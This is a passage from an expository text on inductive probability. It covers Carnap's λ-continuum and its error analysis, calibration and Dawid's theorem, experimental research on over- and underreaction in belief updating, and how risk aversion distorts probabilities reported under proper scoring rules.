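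The best λ depends only on the mixture, not on the sample size. Carnap treated Σr² as a measure of how uniform a population is. If everything is of one kind, Σr² is 1 and Ann's λ of 0 is best. If all kinds are equally common, it is 1/k, which favours Dora, who never changes her probabilities. If the urn's mixture matches the sample, with two thirds blue and a sixth each of green and red, Σr² is 0.5 and the best λ is 3, the value Ben uses. For six draws from that urn, his mean squared error, averaged over the three colours, is 0.0185, against 0.0278 for Ann.

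### Carnap's case against unbiased estimates

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. Many statisticians preferred such estimates, and the straight rule is the only method in Carnap's continuum that gives them. Carnap knew of no rational reason for the preference and used his error formula to argue against it.

In his example there are two kinds, the true proportion of one of them is 0.3, and the sample has ten members. Then Σr² is 0.58, so the best λ is 0.42/0.08, or 5.25. The average estimate is then 0.369, which is too high by 0.069, but the estimates vary much less from sample to sample than those of the straight rule. The variance of 0.00903 and the squared bias of 0.00474 add up to a mean squared error of 0.01377, though French prints 0.01236. The straight rule has no bias, but its variance is 0.0210.

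The biased method thus removes about a third of the error. The improvement is proportionally smaller if we include the randomness of the next draw, since the expected quadratic penalty falls only from 0.231 to 0.224. The method works so well only because Carnap used the true proportion to choose λ. If the true proportion is 0.05, the same λ gives a mean squared error of 0.026, against 0.005 for the straight rule. With ten draws, a λ of 5.25 beats the straight rule only if the true proportion is between about 0.22 and 0.78.

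### A guaranteed but tiny improvement

Carnap had a stronger argument that doesn't require knowing the proportions. He proved that for any finite population with at least two unlike members, we can specify a positive λ that is certain to give a lower mean squared error than the straight rule. The error keeps falling as λ rises from zero to its best value, so if we know that the best λ is at least some positive number, we can safely use that number.

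The lowest possible best value belongs to the most uniform population that is still mixed, with a single odd member. For an urn of N balls in two colours, it is

λ = 4(N − 1)/(N − 2)².

If the urn holds 1,000 balls, this λ is about 0.004. For ten draws and a true proportion of 0.3, using it instead of the straight rule lowers the expected error from 0.02100 to 0.02098. Carnap's own construction does slightly better by using the sample. He supposes that all the unobserved members belong to the kind most common in the sample. If a sample of ten from a population of 1,000 includes three of the rarer kind, the guaranteed λ is about 0.012.

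The theorem refutes the view that an unbiased estimate must be the most accurate, but it barely helps Ben choose between λ = 0 and λ = 3. Its guarantee also applies to the average error over possible samples, not to the error of the estimate he will actually make. If the true proportion is 0.3 and three of ten sampled balls are blue, the straight rule is exactly right and any positive λ makes the estimate worse.

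### Average error and the rarest kind

A method can have a low average error and still do badly on one colour. Suppose the urn is 48% blue, 48% green and 4% red. With six draws, Ben's mean squared error averages 0.018 over the three colours and Ann's 0.030. But for red alone, Ben's error is 0.012 and Ann's is 0.006, because his prior of 1/3 pulls his estimate far above 4%. If red stands for a dangerous side effect, Ann's method may be preferable.

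De Campos and Benavoli (2011), in *Inference with Multinomial Data*, therefore require a method to be at least as accurate as the straight rule for every kind. They look for the largest λ that meets this requirement across a region covering half of all possible mixtures. In large samples, this λ is 6 for two kinds, 1.4 for three and 0.1 for sixteen. They recommend reducing λ as the number of kinds grows, whereas Carnap's c* increases it.

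Their criterion counts the mixtures for which a method does better and ignores the size of the gains and losses. If every mixture of three colours is equally likely, the λ with the lowest expected total error is 3 rather than 1.4. But Ben still has to decide whether he cares about the total error or the error for each colour separately, because the error formula doesn't determine that choice.

### Guarding against the worst case

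Someone with no idea of the true proportion could choose the λ whose largest possible error is smallest. Decision theorists call this the minimax choice. For two kinds, substituting λ² = n into the formula makes the true proportion cancel out, leaving

mean squared error = 1/[4(1 + √n)²].

For ten draws, λ = √n has an expected error of 0.0144, whatever the proportion of each kind. A smaller λ has a larger error when the kinds are equally common, and a larger λ has a larger error when everything is of one kind, so λ = √n has the smallest maximum error. The table gives the errors for ten draws.

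| λ | True proportion 0.5 | True proportion 0.3 | True proportion 0.05 | Largest error for any proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0210 | 0.0048 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0089 | 0.0174 |
| √10, or 3.16 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| 5.25 | 0.0107 | 0.0138 | 0.0260 | 0.0296 |

In Carnap's example, the minimax choice comes close to the lowest possible error of 0.0138 without using the true proportion. But it does badly when one kind is rare. At a proportion of 0.05, its error is three times that of the straight rule. Someone who thinks one kind is often rare in practice would do better with Laplace's λ of 2, whose worst error is only slightly larger than that of the minimax choice.

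The minimax choice of λ also depends on how many draws a person plans to make. Someone planning ten would use λ = 3.16, and someone planning a hundred would use λ = 10. If both see three blue balls in the first ten draws, their probabilities for blue on the next draw are 0.35 and 0.40, even though they have the same evidence and may have started with the same opinion about the urn. In Carnap's rule, a larger λ expresses greater confidence, before any draws, that the two colours are about equally common, and planning to draw more balls is no reason for such confidence.

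Either person can keep the chosen λ throughout and conditionalize without inconsistency. But no fixed prior is minimax for every sample size. If the person who planned ten draws decides to continue to a hundred, they can either keep λ = 3.16, which is not minimax for the longer sample, or switch to λ = 10, which violates conditionalization.

### Judging a method without already having one

Except for the minimax choice and Carnap's tiny guaranteed value, these comparisons require some opinion about the true mixture. Carnap stipulated the mixture, so his comparison was purely mathematical, but applying the result to a real urn requires an opinion about what the urn contains. Lenz (1956), in *Carnap on Defining "Degree of Confirmation"*, raised this difficulty and thought Carnap would probably accept it, since Carnap had written that an estimate of a method's success makes sense only "on the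 basis of a chosen inductive method". Carnap drafted a reply to Lenz, *On the Choice of an Inductive Method*, in 1956–57.

David Lewis compared the problem to consumer magazines that rank one another, so that a reader must know which magazine to trust before finding out which to trust. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) proposed at least excluding any method that, by its own estimate, is less accurate than some rival. He called the remaining methods immodest and argued that only they deserve lasting trust.

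Ben's method appears to fail this test. After the six draws, his credences give an expected Σr² of 0.467 for the urn, and Carnap's formula then gives a best λ of 4. If he switches to 4, the same calculation gives 4.8, and so on. For a very large population and this sample, only λ = 9 leads back to the same value. Lewis proved that on Carnap's measure of error exactly one λ passes the test for any given sample. But if the sample is empty or all of one kind, that λ is 0, which gives the straight rule and its premature certainty. Lewis thought this absurd and preferred to fault the measure of error.

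That diagnosis seems right. Carnap's measure averages over all the samples of a given size that the urn could have produced, even though Ben knows which one it produced. For his actual sample, his own estimate of 5/9 has the lowest expected squared error by his credences. Lewis considered averaging only over samples that include the known evidence, but found that the straight rule was still the only immodest method when there was no evidence.

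Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, compared the proposal to the statistical practice of taking a pilot sample before choosing a method. According to Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, Spielman concluded that every λ is immodest, and the philosopher Paul Horwich later claimed to prove this without Lewis's approximations. If they are right, the test excludes no value of λ.

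### Estimating λ from the sample

Holm proposes replacing the unknown proportions in Carnap's formula with those observed so far and recalculating λ as the sample grows. Kuipers had already discussed a similar procedure in *Some estimates of the optimum inductive method* (1986). Holm's method gives λ = 3 for Ben's four blue balls, one green and one red, but after a single ball it gives λ = 0, which is the straight rule again. Holm therefore applies the correction only once the sample is large enough, and argues that the method will then have a lower error than any constant λ except the best one.

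Small samples also tend to look more uneven than the population they come from. Holm shows that the expected value of Σr² in a sample of n exceeds the true value by (1 − Σr²)/n. Correcting for this lowers the estimate of Σr² based on Ben's sample from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises λ from 3 to 9, the same value that passed Lewis's test.

In the 1960s, I. J. Good proposed estimating λ by choosing the value that makes the observed sample most probable. For Ben's sample, that value is about 12.2. The table compares the three methods and shows what would have happened if one of the blue balls had been green.

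| Method of estimating λ | λ for 4 blue, 1 green, 1 red | Probability of blue | λ for 3 blue, 2 green, 1 red | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed proportions | 3 | 0.56 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Observed proportions, corrected for sample size | 9 | 0.47 | without limit | 0.33 |
| Value that makes the sample most probable | 12.2 | 0.44 | without limit | 0.33 |

Changing one ball makes two of the methods give the draws no weight. Six observations contain very little information about λ. Ben's sequence of colours has probability 1/663 with λ = 12.2 and 1/840 with λ = 3, so it barely favours the larger value.

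More draws from the same urn would help less than one might expect. As part of a prior, λ describes how strongly mixtures tend to cluster around equal proportions, and a single urn provides only one mixture. Even if Ben learned that the urn was exactly two thirds blue and a sixth each of green and red, that mixture would be only about 14% more likely with λ = 5 than with λ = 3. He would also no longer need λ to predict draws from this urn.

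Other urns filled by the same owner would be better evidence. Since the total error is linear in Σr², Ben can find the λ with the lowest expected error by putting those urns' average Σr² into Carnap's formula. If that average is 0.6, the formula gives λ = 1.5. His current λ of 3 is optimal for an average of 0.5, which is what his prior leads him to expect.

Festa (1993), in *Optimum inductive methods*, likewise argues that background knowledge and the goal of an inquiry should restrict the choice of prior, and takes that goal to be closeness to the truth. Kuipers explains that Festa distinguishes the choice that is best given the true probabilities, which generalizes Carnap's result, from the choice that is best given what the investigator knows. Ben can use only the second, and how well it guides him depends on how similar this urn is to those he has seen before.

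### Learning λ by conditionalization

Ben could also treat λ as unknown. Suppose that before the draws he gives equal credence to λ = 1 and λ = 9. His sample is 2.8 times as probable with λ = 9 as with λ = 1, so after the six draws his credence in λ = 9 is 0.74. The probability of blue is 0.62 with λ = 1 and 0.47 with λ = 9, and weighting these by his new credences gives 0.51.

This is ordinary conditionalization. Holm proves in general that updating the credences in different values of λ along with the predictions gives the same result as averaging the priors at the start and conditionalizing the average. The order of the draws still doesn't matter, and all the arguments for conditionalization apply.

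But the predictions no longer follow Carnap's rule. If the red ball had been green, the sample would have been very slight evidence for λ = 1, and Ben's probability for blue would have been 0.55 instead of 0.51. The number of blue balls and the sample size are the same in both cases, so he violates the sufficientness postulate. His prior is more general, and Carnap's rule is the special case in which λ is known.

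Someone who keeps recalculating λ from the observed proportions gives up conditionalization as well. After the original six draws, this method gives drawing blue and then green a probability of 0.1034, but green and then blue 0.1026. The difference is small, but nothing Ben believes about the urn justifies it. Holm accepts the departure from conditionalization because a prior over λ would need a justification. It would, but recalculation needs one too, because Ben has to decide how large a sample he needs before he starts adjusting λ.

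## Why coherent judgments can still be miscalibrated

Suppose the owner fills 81 urns with blue, green and red balls, and Ben draws two balls from each, putting each one back. He keeps λ at 3 and treats the urns as unrelated, so his probability that the third ball from an urn will be blue is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, depending on whether he has seen no, one or two blue balls from that urn. The table groups his 81 forecasts by the probability he stated.

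| Ben's probability for blue | Urns | Third ball blue | Share blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 14 | 0.78 |

Ben's credences are coherent and he has conditionalized on every ball, yet the shares in the last column are more extreme than his forecasts. A calibration curve plots such shares against the stated probabilities. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and Ben's curve is steeper. Luck could explain part of the gap. If 0.6 were the right probability of blue for all 18 urns in the bottom row, 14 or more blue balls would still turn up about 9% of the time. If the same shares appeared in thousands of urns, there would be little doubt that Ben is miscalibrated.

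This check only compares the probabilities a person stated with what happened. Dawid stresses that it does not require the events to have "true" probabilities, or even to resemble one another.

### Splitting the quadratic score

Calibration is one part of the quadratic score. In a group of forecasts with stated probability f, where the event happens in a share s of the cases, the average penalty is s(1 − s) + (f − s)². Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, gives

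average penalty = r(1 − r) − discrimination + miscalibration,

where r is the overall share of blue. Miscalibration is the average of (f − s)², and discrimination is the average of (s − r)², which is large when a person's forecasts separate the urns where blue is likely from those where it isn't. Here r is 27/81, or 1/3, so r(1 − r) is 0.222 for everyone.

| | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average penalty |
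|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, λ = 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.167 |
| Carnap's rule with λ = 1 | 0.11, 0.44, 0.78 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| Ben, λ = 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.074 | 0.160 |
| Dora, who never learns | always 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 |

Dora is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. Ann and Ben sort the urns into the same three groups, so their discrimination is equal and they differ only in the numbers they attach to the groups. Someone with λ = 1 would attach the best numbers, because that value happens to fit how this owner fills urns.

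The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration alone is therefore a bad basis for rewarding forecasters over a short run. If Ben knew that about a third of all third balls were blue, and were paid only for calibration, he would do well to say 1/3 every time and ignore the two balls he had drawn from each urn.

### Dawid's theorem

Suppose Ben works through an endless row of urns and learns the colour of the third ball from each urn before he moves to the next. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who gets such feedback and conditionalizes on it gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

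The theorem covers any way of selecting forecasts for the test, as long as each is selected using only information available before its outcome. The selection might contain every forecast close to 0.6, or every forecast made just after a red ball. If the selection is infinite, the forecaster is certain that the gap between the average selected forecast and the share of selected events that happen will shrink to zero.

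To prove this, let Yᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the forecast. Since pᵢ is the forecaster's own expectation of Yᵢ given everything known at the time, the expected error Yᵢ − pᵢ is zero. Now consider the running total of the errors on the selected forecasts, with the kth error divided by k. At every step, the forecaster expects this total to stay the same, so it is a martingale. Its variance is at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or π²/24. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1, and a standard lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors goes to zero.

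This proof concerns only what Ben believes about himself, not the urns, and he can be wrong. Before he started, his credence was about 0.999 that the share of blue in his first thousand forecasts of 0.6 would be between 0.55 and 0.65. If the share turns out to be 0.78, he will still forecast 0.6 at the next urn where he draws two blue balls, because he regards the urns as unrelated and λ as known.

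The freedom to choose which draws to select matters because the simplest test is easy to pass. In Dawid's example, a forecaster uses Laplace's rule. If the frequency of blue converges, the forecasts approach it and look calibrated, even if the order of the balls follows a pattern. In a sequence that alternates between blue and not blue, the forecasts approach 1/2 and half the balls are blue. But if we select only the draws that follow a blue ball, none of them is blue.

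### Correcting oneself

Someone who uses Ben's forecasts can read his 0.6 as 0.78. Ben can't do this as easily, because he already had the record of earlier urns when he said 0.6, so he would be giving one event two probabilities on the same evidence. His 0.6 should already have included any adjustment the record called for. Dawid concludes that a person who recalibrates forecasts made with feedback is incoherent.

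Miscalibration is common, but coherence requires forecasters to give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. This conflicts with what statisticians call Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give zero probability to something that could really happen. The conflict shook Dawid's confidence in coherence as a universal standard, but he still would not accept bad forecasts. He suggested that people treat their own credences the way doctors treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, which they use while it works and replace when it fails. He admitted that the replacement might be no better.

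In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion Dawid drew from it. He argued that a complete set of credences already specifies how its owner would respond to any possible record, so a bad record cannot be a new reason to change them. He added that no human can draw up such a set.

Suppose Ben had started with a credence of 0.01 that the owner's urns fit λ = 1 and 0.99 that they fit λ = 3. If we consider only whether each ball was blue, the results from the 81 urns are about 190 times as probable with λ = 1 as with λ = 3. His credence in λ = 1 rises to 0.66, and after two blue balls from a new urn he gives blue a probability of 0.73. Conditionalization has made most of the correction that recalibration would have made, because his prior gave λ = 1 some credence. But if he had given it none, or if the owner used a method he had never thought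 of, he could correct himself only by replacing the prior.

Because Ben is unsure of λ, he also treats the urns as dependent, since what he learns from one changes his probabilities for the next. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that the same is true of anyone who doubts their own calibration. If the same person estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, a large error in one estimate is evidence about the other, even though the two quantities seem unrelated.

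The theorem fails without feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a person who does not learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, before any draw from a new urn, Ben gives blue a probability of 1/3 on each of the next thousand draws. But his credence that the share of blue will fall within 0.05 of 1/3 is only 0.13, because he thinks the urn may well hold a lot of blue or hardly any. Psychologists usually test calibration with lists of questions and no feedback, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that someone was incoherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein nevertheless suspected that the widespread overconfidence in such tests was real.

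Calibration curves can also mislead outsiders. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt on using these curves to correct probabilities. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities may not add up to 1. Ben's curve, for example, turns his 0.6 for blue into 0.78 and his 0.4 for "not blue" into 0.44.

### Is the certainty arrogant?

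Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent set of credences guarantees its own calibration, a question Dawid had left open. As in Putnam's diagonal argument, an urn owner could always produce whichever result Ben thought less likely, so Ben's low forecasts would always be too low and his high ones too high.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* strengthens the result. In one game, two players take turns extending a sequence of results, each adding as many as they like. On every turn, whatever Player 1 has done, Player 2 can contradict the forecasts until the average error on either the low ones or the high ones is at least 0.25. In topology, a set of sequences that Player 2 can always avoid in this way counts as negligibly small. So for any forecaster, the sequences on which they are calibrated are rare in this sense, even though a coherent forecaster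 gives them probability 1. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) concludes that the standard theory requires a kind of arrogance, because it forbids people to think they might be fooled in the long run.

The charge depends on whether this sense of "rare" should worry anyone. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences of coin tosses in which the frequency of heads settles at one half are also topologically rare, yet few people would therefore doubt that a fair coin lands heads about half the time. Belot accepts that if a process has finitely many results with stable chances, as draws from a single well-shaken urn do, anyone whose prior excludes no range of those chances is essentially guaranteed to find the true ones. His objection has more force where stable chances aren't guaranteed, as with the weather or an owner who might be reacting to Ben.

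In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the charge affects only those who require the addition law to hold for infinite lists of exclusive propositions. Someone who requires it only for finite lists can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) deny that the resulting credences are really modest. Allowing for several values of λ seems a more useful kind of modesty for Ben, since it changes what he says about the next ball.

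### How people revise their probabilities

Ben follows his rule exactly, but real people may not. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and others used bags of poker chips to test how far people depart from conditionalization. In his best-known example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips with replacement, getting eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by 7/3, so the four extra reds give odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. People typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8, and Edwards called this underreaction conservatism. An answer of 0.75 would be correct if there were only about 1.3 extra red chips instead of four.

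Other problems seem to show the opposite. In one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41, but the most common answer is 0.8. People use the witness's reliability and neglect the base rate, the 15% of cabs that are blue.

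A formula that economists use to analyse such answers allows for both errors:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Conditionalization sets both a and c to 1. An answer of 0.75 in Edwards's problem corresponds to c = 0.32. The value of a has no effect there because the prior odds are even. The answer of 0.8 in the cab problem corresponds to a = 0 and c = 1.

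The economist Daniel Benjamin surveyed this literature in 2019. In 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers using the simplest designs, with two hypotheses and symmetric evidence, he found that underinference was "by far the dominant direction of bias". It was worse when each observation was more informative. He also found that people on average gave prior probabilities too little weight. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that when people in these experiments saw a single observation, it was never weaker evidence than a chip drawn from a bag with a 60:40 mixture.

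An experiment with 500 people tested a much wider range of evidence strengths than earlier studies had. Participants saw one card from either a green deck with more spades than diamonds or a purple deck with more diamonds than spades, and judged how likely it was to have come from each deck. Almost everyone adjusted their probabilities in the right direction. When the mixture was more lopsided than about 60:40, they adjusted too little, as in earlier studies. When it was more even, they adjusted too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The same pattern appeared when the prior probability of a deck was 1/4 or 1/3, and participants neglected these base rates only modestly.

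Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. In one version of their model, the average perceived strength is kSᵝ, where S is the size of the log likelihood ratio and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, for illustration, and people switch from updating too much to updating too little at 60:40, a spade that should move someone from 0.5 to 0.525 moves them to 0.55, and one that should move them to 0.835 moves them only to 0.69. The effect was larger among people who were less experienced with the task or less sure of their answers, which supports this explanation.

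Card problems look like a mathematics test, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game unfolded. The fans overreacted to baskets in the opening quarter, when a basket has little effect on who wins, and underreacted to baskets in the final quarter.

Market prices can be tested indirectly, although there is no correct answer to compare them with. A person who conditionalizes should expect the squared changes in a probability p to add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). When Ben, after his original six draws, watches the seventh ball, his credence that the eighth will be blue goes from 5/9 to either 0.6 or 0.5, and both quantities have an expected value of about 0.0025. Swings that later reverse add to the squared changes without reducing uncertainty. In about 260,000 sporting events and some twenty years of options on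 American shares, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, but by about the right amount or too little near the end. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than that from the experiments.

Whether people underreact or overreact to information also depends on what they are asked to judge. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants two tasks with the same information. Participants underreacted when they judged which underlying state was true and overreacted when they predicted future outcomes. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe underreaction in laboratory inference and overreaction in surveys of economic forecasts, and add that overreaction in forecasts is more common at long horizons and for short-lived fluctuations.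 Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute such differences to limited attention and predict overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. Underreaction to strong evidence about a few fixed hypotheses is therefore well established, but it does not extend to all learning.

### Over- and underreaction as a wrong λ

For predictions from urns like the owner's, Carnap's rule gives an exact description of both errors. Suppose the right value for the urns is λ*, and a person with the right priors uses λ after n draws from each. The person's calibration curve is then a straight line with slope

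(n + λ)/(n + λ*).

Ben's λ of 3 is too large for urns that fit λ* = 1, so he reacts too little to the evidence, like Edwards's participants, and his curve has a slope of 5/3. Ann's λ of 0 is too small, so she overreacts, and her curve has a slope of 2/3. The right λ depends on the urns, and Ben's would be exactly right for an owner whose urns fit λ* = 3.

Edwards's bags do not fit this description. A person who knows that a bag is either 70% or 30% red should not use Carnap's rule with any λ, because the correct probabilities do not rise in equal steps. After a thousand draws, it would hardly matter whether Ben's λ was 3 or 30, but someone with c = 0.32 discounts the thousandth chip as heavily as the first. Carnap's rule also cannot describe a person who gives too little weight to both the prior and the evidence, because its two weights always add up to 1. The formula with a and c can, because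 both can be too small, which pulls the answers towards equal probabilities.

A single λ also cannot make someone learn too much from small samples and too little from large ones. Suppose λ* is 3 and someone always gives the observed frequency half the weight, which amounts to using a λ equal to n, the number of balls drawn. After one blue ball they give blue 0.67 when they should say 0.5, and after forty blue balls in sixty they say 0.5 when they should say 0.65. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found a similar tendency in people to attend too much to the proportion in a sample and too little to its size.

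The gap between inference and forecasting departs even further from Carnap's rule, because it makes a person's judgments conflict with one another. Suppose an urn is equally likely to be three quarters blue or one quarter blue, and a blue ball is drawn. The probability that the urn is mostly blue is then 0.75, and the probability that the next ball is blue is 0.625. Someone who says 0.65 for the urn and 0.7 for the next ball has underreacted about the urn and overreacted about the ball. These credences are also incoherent, because a credence of 0.65 that the urn is mostly blue implies 0.575 for the next ball.

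## Stated probabilities distorted by attitudes to risk

A person's forecasts might be too close to one half because of risk aversion as well as underreaction. Someone whose credence in blue is 0.78 might state 0.72 because a more extreme forecast puts more money at risk. Anyone who wants to correct people's beliefs must first find out whether their stated probabilities match their credences.

### The cost of an extreme report

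Suppose an experimenter asks Ben to report a probability r that the next ball drawn will be blue. The experimenter pays him 1 − (1 − r)² pounds if the ball is blue and 1 − r² pounds if it isn't, which is a pound minus the quadratic penalty. As in the accuracy argument for conditionalization, the expected penalty is lowest when Ben reports his own credence p, so he should report p if he wants to maximize expected money. A payment scheme is called a proper scoring rule if reporting one's own credence maximizes the expected payment.

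Ben has little incentive to avoid small misstatements of his credence. A report that misses it by 0.05 lowers his expected payment by only a quarter of a penny, so even mild caution can outweigh the loss. Suppose his credence is 0.757. An honest report pays 94p if the ball is blue and 43p if it isn't, while a report of 0.70 pays 91p or 51p. The lower report costs him 3p if the ball is blue and gains him 8p if it isn't. A report of 0.5 removes the risk by paying 75p either way.

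In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove that risk aversion distorts reported probabilities under a wide class of proper scoring rules. When there are two possible results, a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility reports a number between one half and their credence, and more risk-averse people report numbers closer to one half. With three or more results, the ratios between the reported probabilities are closer to one than the ratios between the credences, but an individual report can move past the equal share. In one of their examples, a person with credences of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65 reports 0.347 for the first result, which is above the equal share of one third.

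### From the report back to the credence

Let a be the payment if the ball is blue and b the payment if it isn't. Ben now maximizes pU(a) + (1 − p)U(b). At the best report, raising r slightly adds as much expected utility in the blue case as it takes away in the other:

p × 2(1 − r) × U′(a) = (1 − p) × 2r × U′(b),

where U′ is the utility of a little more money. Rearranging gives his credence in terms of his report:

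p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × U′(b)/U′(a).

If his utility is the square root of the payment, the last fraction is √(a/b). For a report of 0.70, a is 0.91 and b is 0.51, so the odds are 7/3 × √(0.91/0.51), or 3.12, and his credence is about 0.757. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) derives a formula of this kind for proper scoring rules in general.

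Shading can make a coherent person look incoherent. After the six draws, Ben's credences are 5/9 for blue and 2/9 each for green and red. If the experimenter pays him separately for each colour and he has square-root utility, he will report 0.542, 0.282 and 0.282. These add up to 1.106, almost as much as Cara's incoherent credences do. The formula recovers his credences from these reports. An experimenter who asked only about blue and "not blue" would not notice the shading, because his reports of 0.542 and 0.458 would add up to 1.

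The correction also depends on what Ben counts as part of the payment. Multiplying all the payments by ten would not change his reports, because square-root utility implies the same attitude to proportional risks at every scale. But if he also received a fixed £10 for taking part and counted it as part of the payment, he would report a credence of 0.757 as 0.753 instead of 0.70. Someone who considered their entire wealth would report almost exactly their credence when only a pound is at stake. But Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that people in experiments are noticeably risk-averse even about small gambles.

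### People who weight probabilities unevenly

The formula assumes that Ben weights each result by its probability. Many people don't, and Hana, who squares her probabilities, is an extreme case. In the more general theory that Kothiyal and colleagues use, a person gives the event a weight W when it brings the better payment, and gives the worse payment a weight of 1 − W. For r above one half, the same derivation applies with W in place of p. So a report of 0.70 corresponds to a weight of 0.757, which must still be converted into a credence.

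Kothiyal and colleagues illustrate this with the weighting function w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65). It gives probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95% weights of about 0.13, 0.45 and 0.86. A weight of 0.757 corresponds to a credence of 0.87. The table shows the credences implied by several reports under each assumption.

| Report | Credence, with square-root utility | Credence, with square-root utility and uneven weights |
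|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | anything from 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The top row shows a problem that no formula can correct. If a person's credence in blue is close to one half, blue and "not blue" each get a weight below one half when they bring the better payment. Moving the report away from 0.5 in either direction then looks like a bad gamble, so the person reports 0.5 and takes the certain 75p. Ben's credence of 5/9 is close enough to one half that, with these weights, he would do the same, and nobody could tell him apart from someone who thinks blue and "not blue" equally likely.

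Kothiyal and colleagues remove the flat stretch by adding a pound to the payment for blue, so that blue always pays more. With square-root utility and the same weights, credences of 5/9 and 1/2 then lead to reports of about 0.41 and 0.38, respectively. Both reports are well below the credences, but they differ from each other, so an experimenter who knows the person's utility and weights can recover the credences. Without this correction, the reports are useless as measures of credence.

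### Calibrating each person on known chances

It takes a lot of work to measure someone's utility, for instance through trade-offs between prizes, and then their probability weights. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) avoided both measurements in *A truth serum for non-bayesians* by asking each participant to report probabilities for events whose chances are known. If someone reports 0.70 for a dice roll with an 85% chance of success, and also reports 0.70 for some uncertain event, their corrected probability for that event is 0.85. The person's utility and weights affect both reports in the same way, so neither has to be measured.

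The participants first made 100 judgments about shares on the Amsterdam exchange. For each, they saw a graph of a share's price from January to June, without the name or the year, and judged the probability that the price on 31 December lay in a marked range. They then judged 20 statements about two ten-sided dice, such as that the result would be between 1 and 25. According to *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*, some participants were paid up to €20 for one judgment chosen at random, and others were paid up to 17 cents for each of the 120. Paying for every judgment should reduce the distortion from attitudes to risk, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, but only for people who think about their total earnings.

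The dice judgments showed that a correction was needed. Participants reported exactly one half about 15% of the time, although only 5% of the dice events had that chance. The correction also brought the share judgments closer to additivity, the law that the probability of at least one of several exclusive propositions is the sum of their probabilities. Shading alone can break additivity, as in Ben's three reports, but a correction would completely remove the departures it causes. The departures that remained must therefore have another source, such as careless answers, incoherent beliefs or a different attitude to unknown chances.

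Corrections can be small. In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) used an earlier version of the method. They had 21 students choose among gambles with known chances and used the choices to correct the probabilities the students reported. They excluded three students whose choices gave no usable correction. For the other 18, the reported and corrected probabilities differed by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a third of them matched exactly. All the judgments counted towards the students' pay, which may have reduced the distortion, and the sample is too small to show that corrections are unnecessary elsewhere.

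The method assumes that people believe the chances they are told. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) give evidence that reports more concentrated than the known truth may reflect what people believe. Suppose someone is told that a dice roll has a 0.80 chance of success, but believes the chance is 0.75 and reports that. The method would attribute the difference to their attitude to risk, and would wrongly raise an equally honest report of 0.75 for a share price to 0.80. The correction would also be wrong if the person were more cautious about share prices than about dice. Kothiyal and colleagues note that decision theorists disagree on whether this extra caution is part of a person's beliefs or of their attitude to decisions.

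### Corrections based on average attitudes

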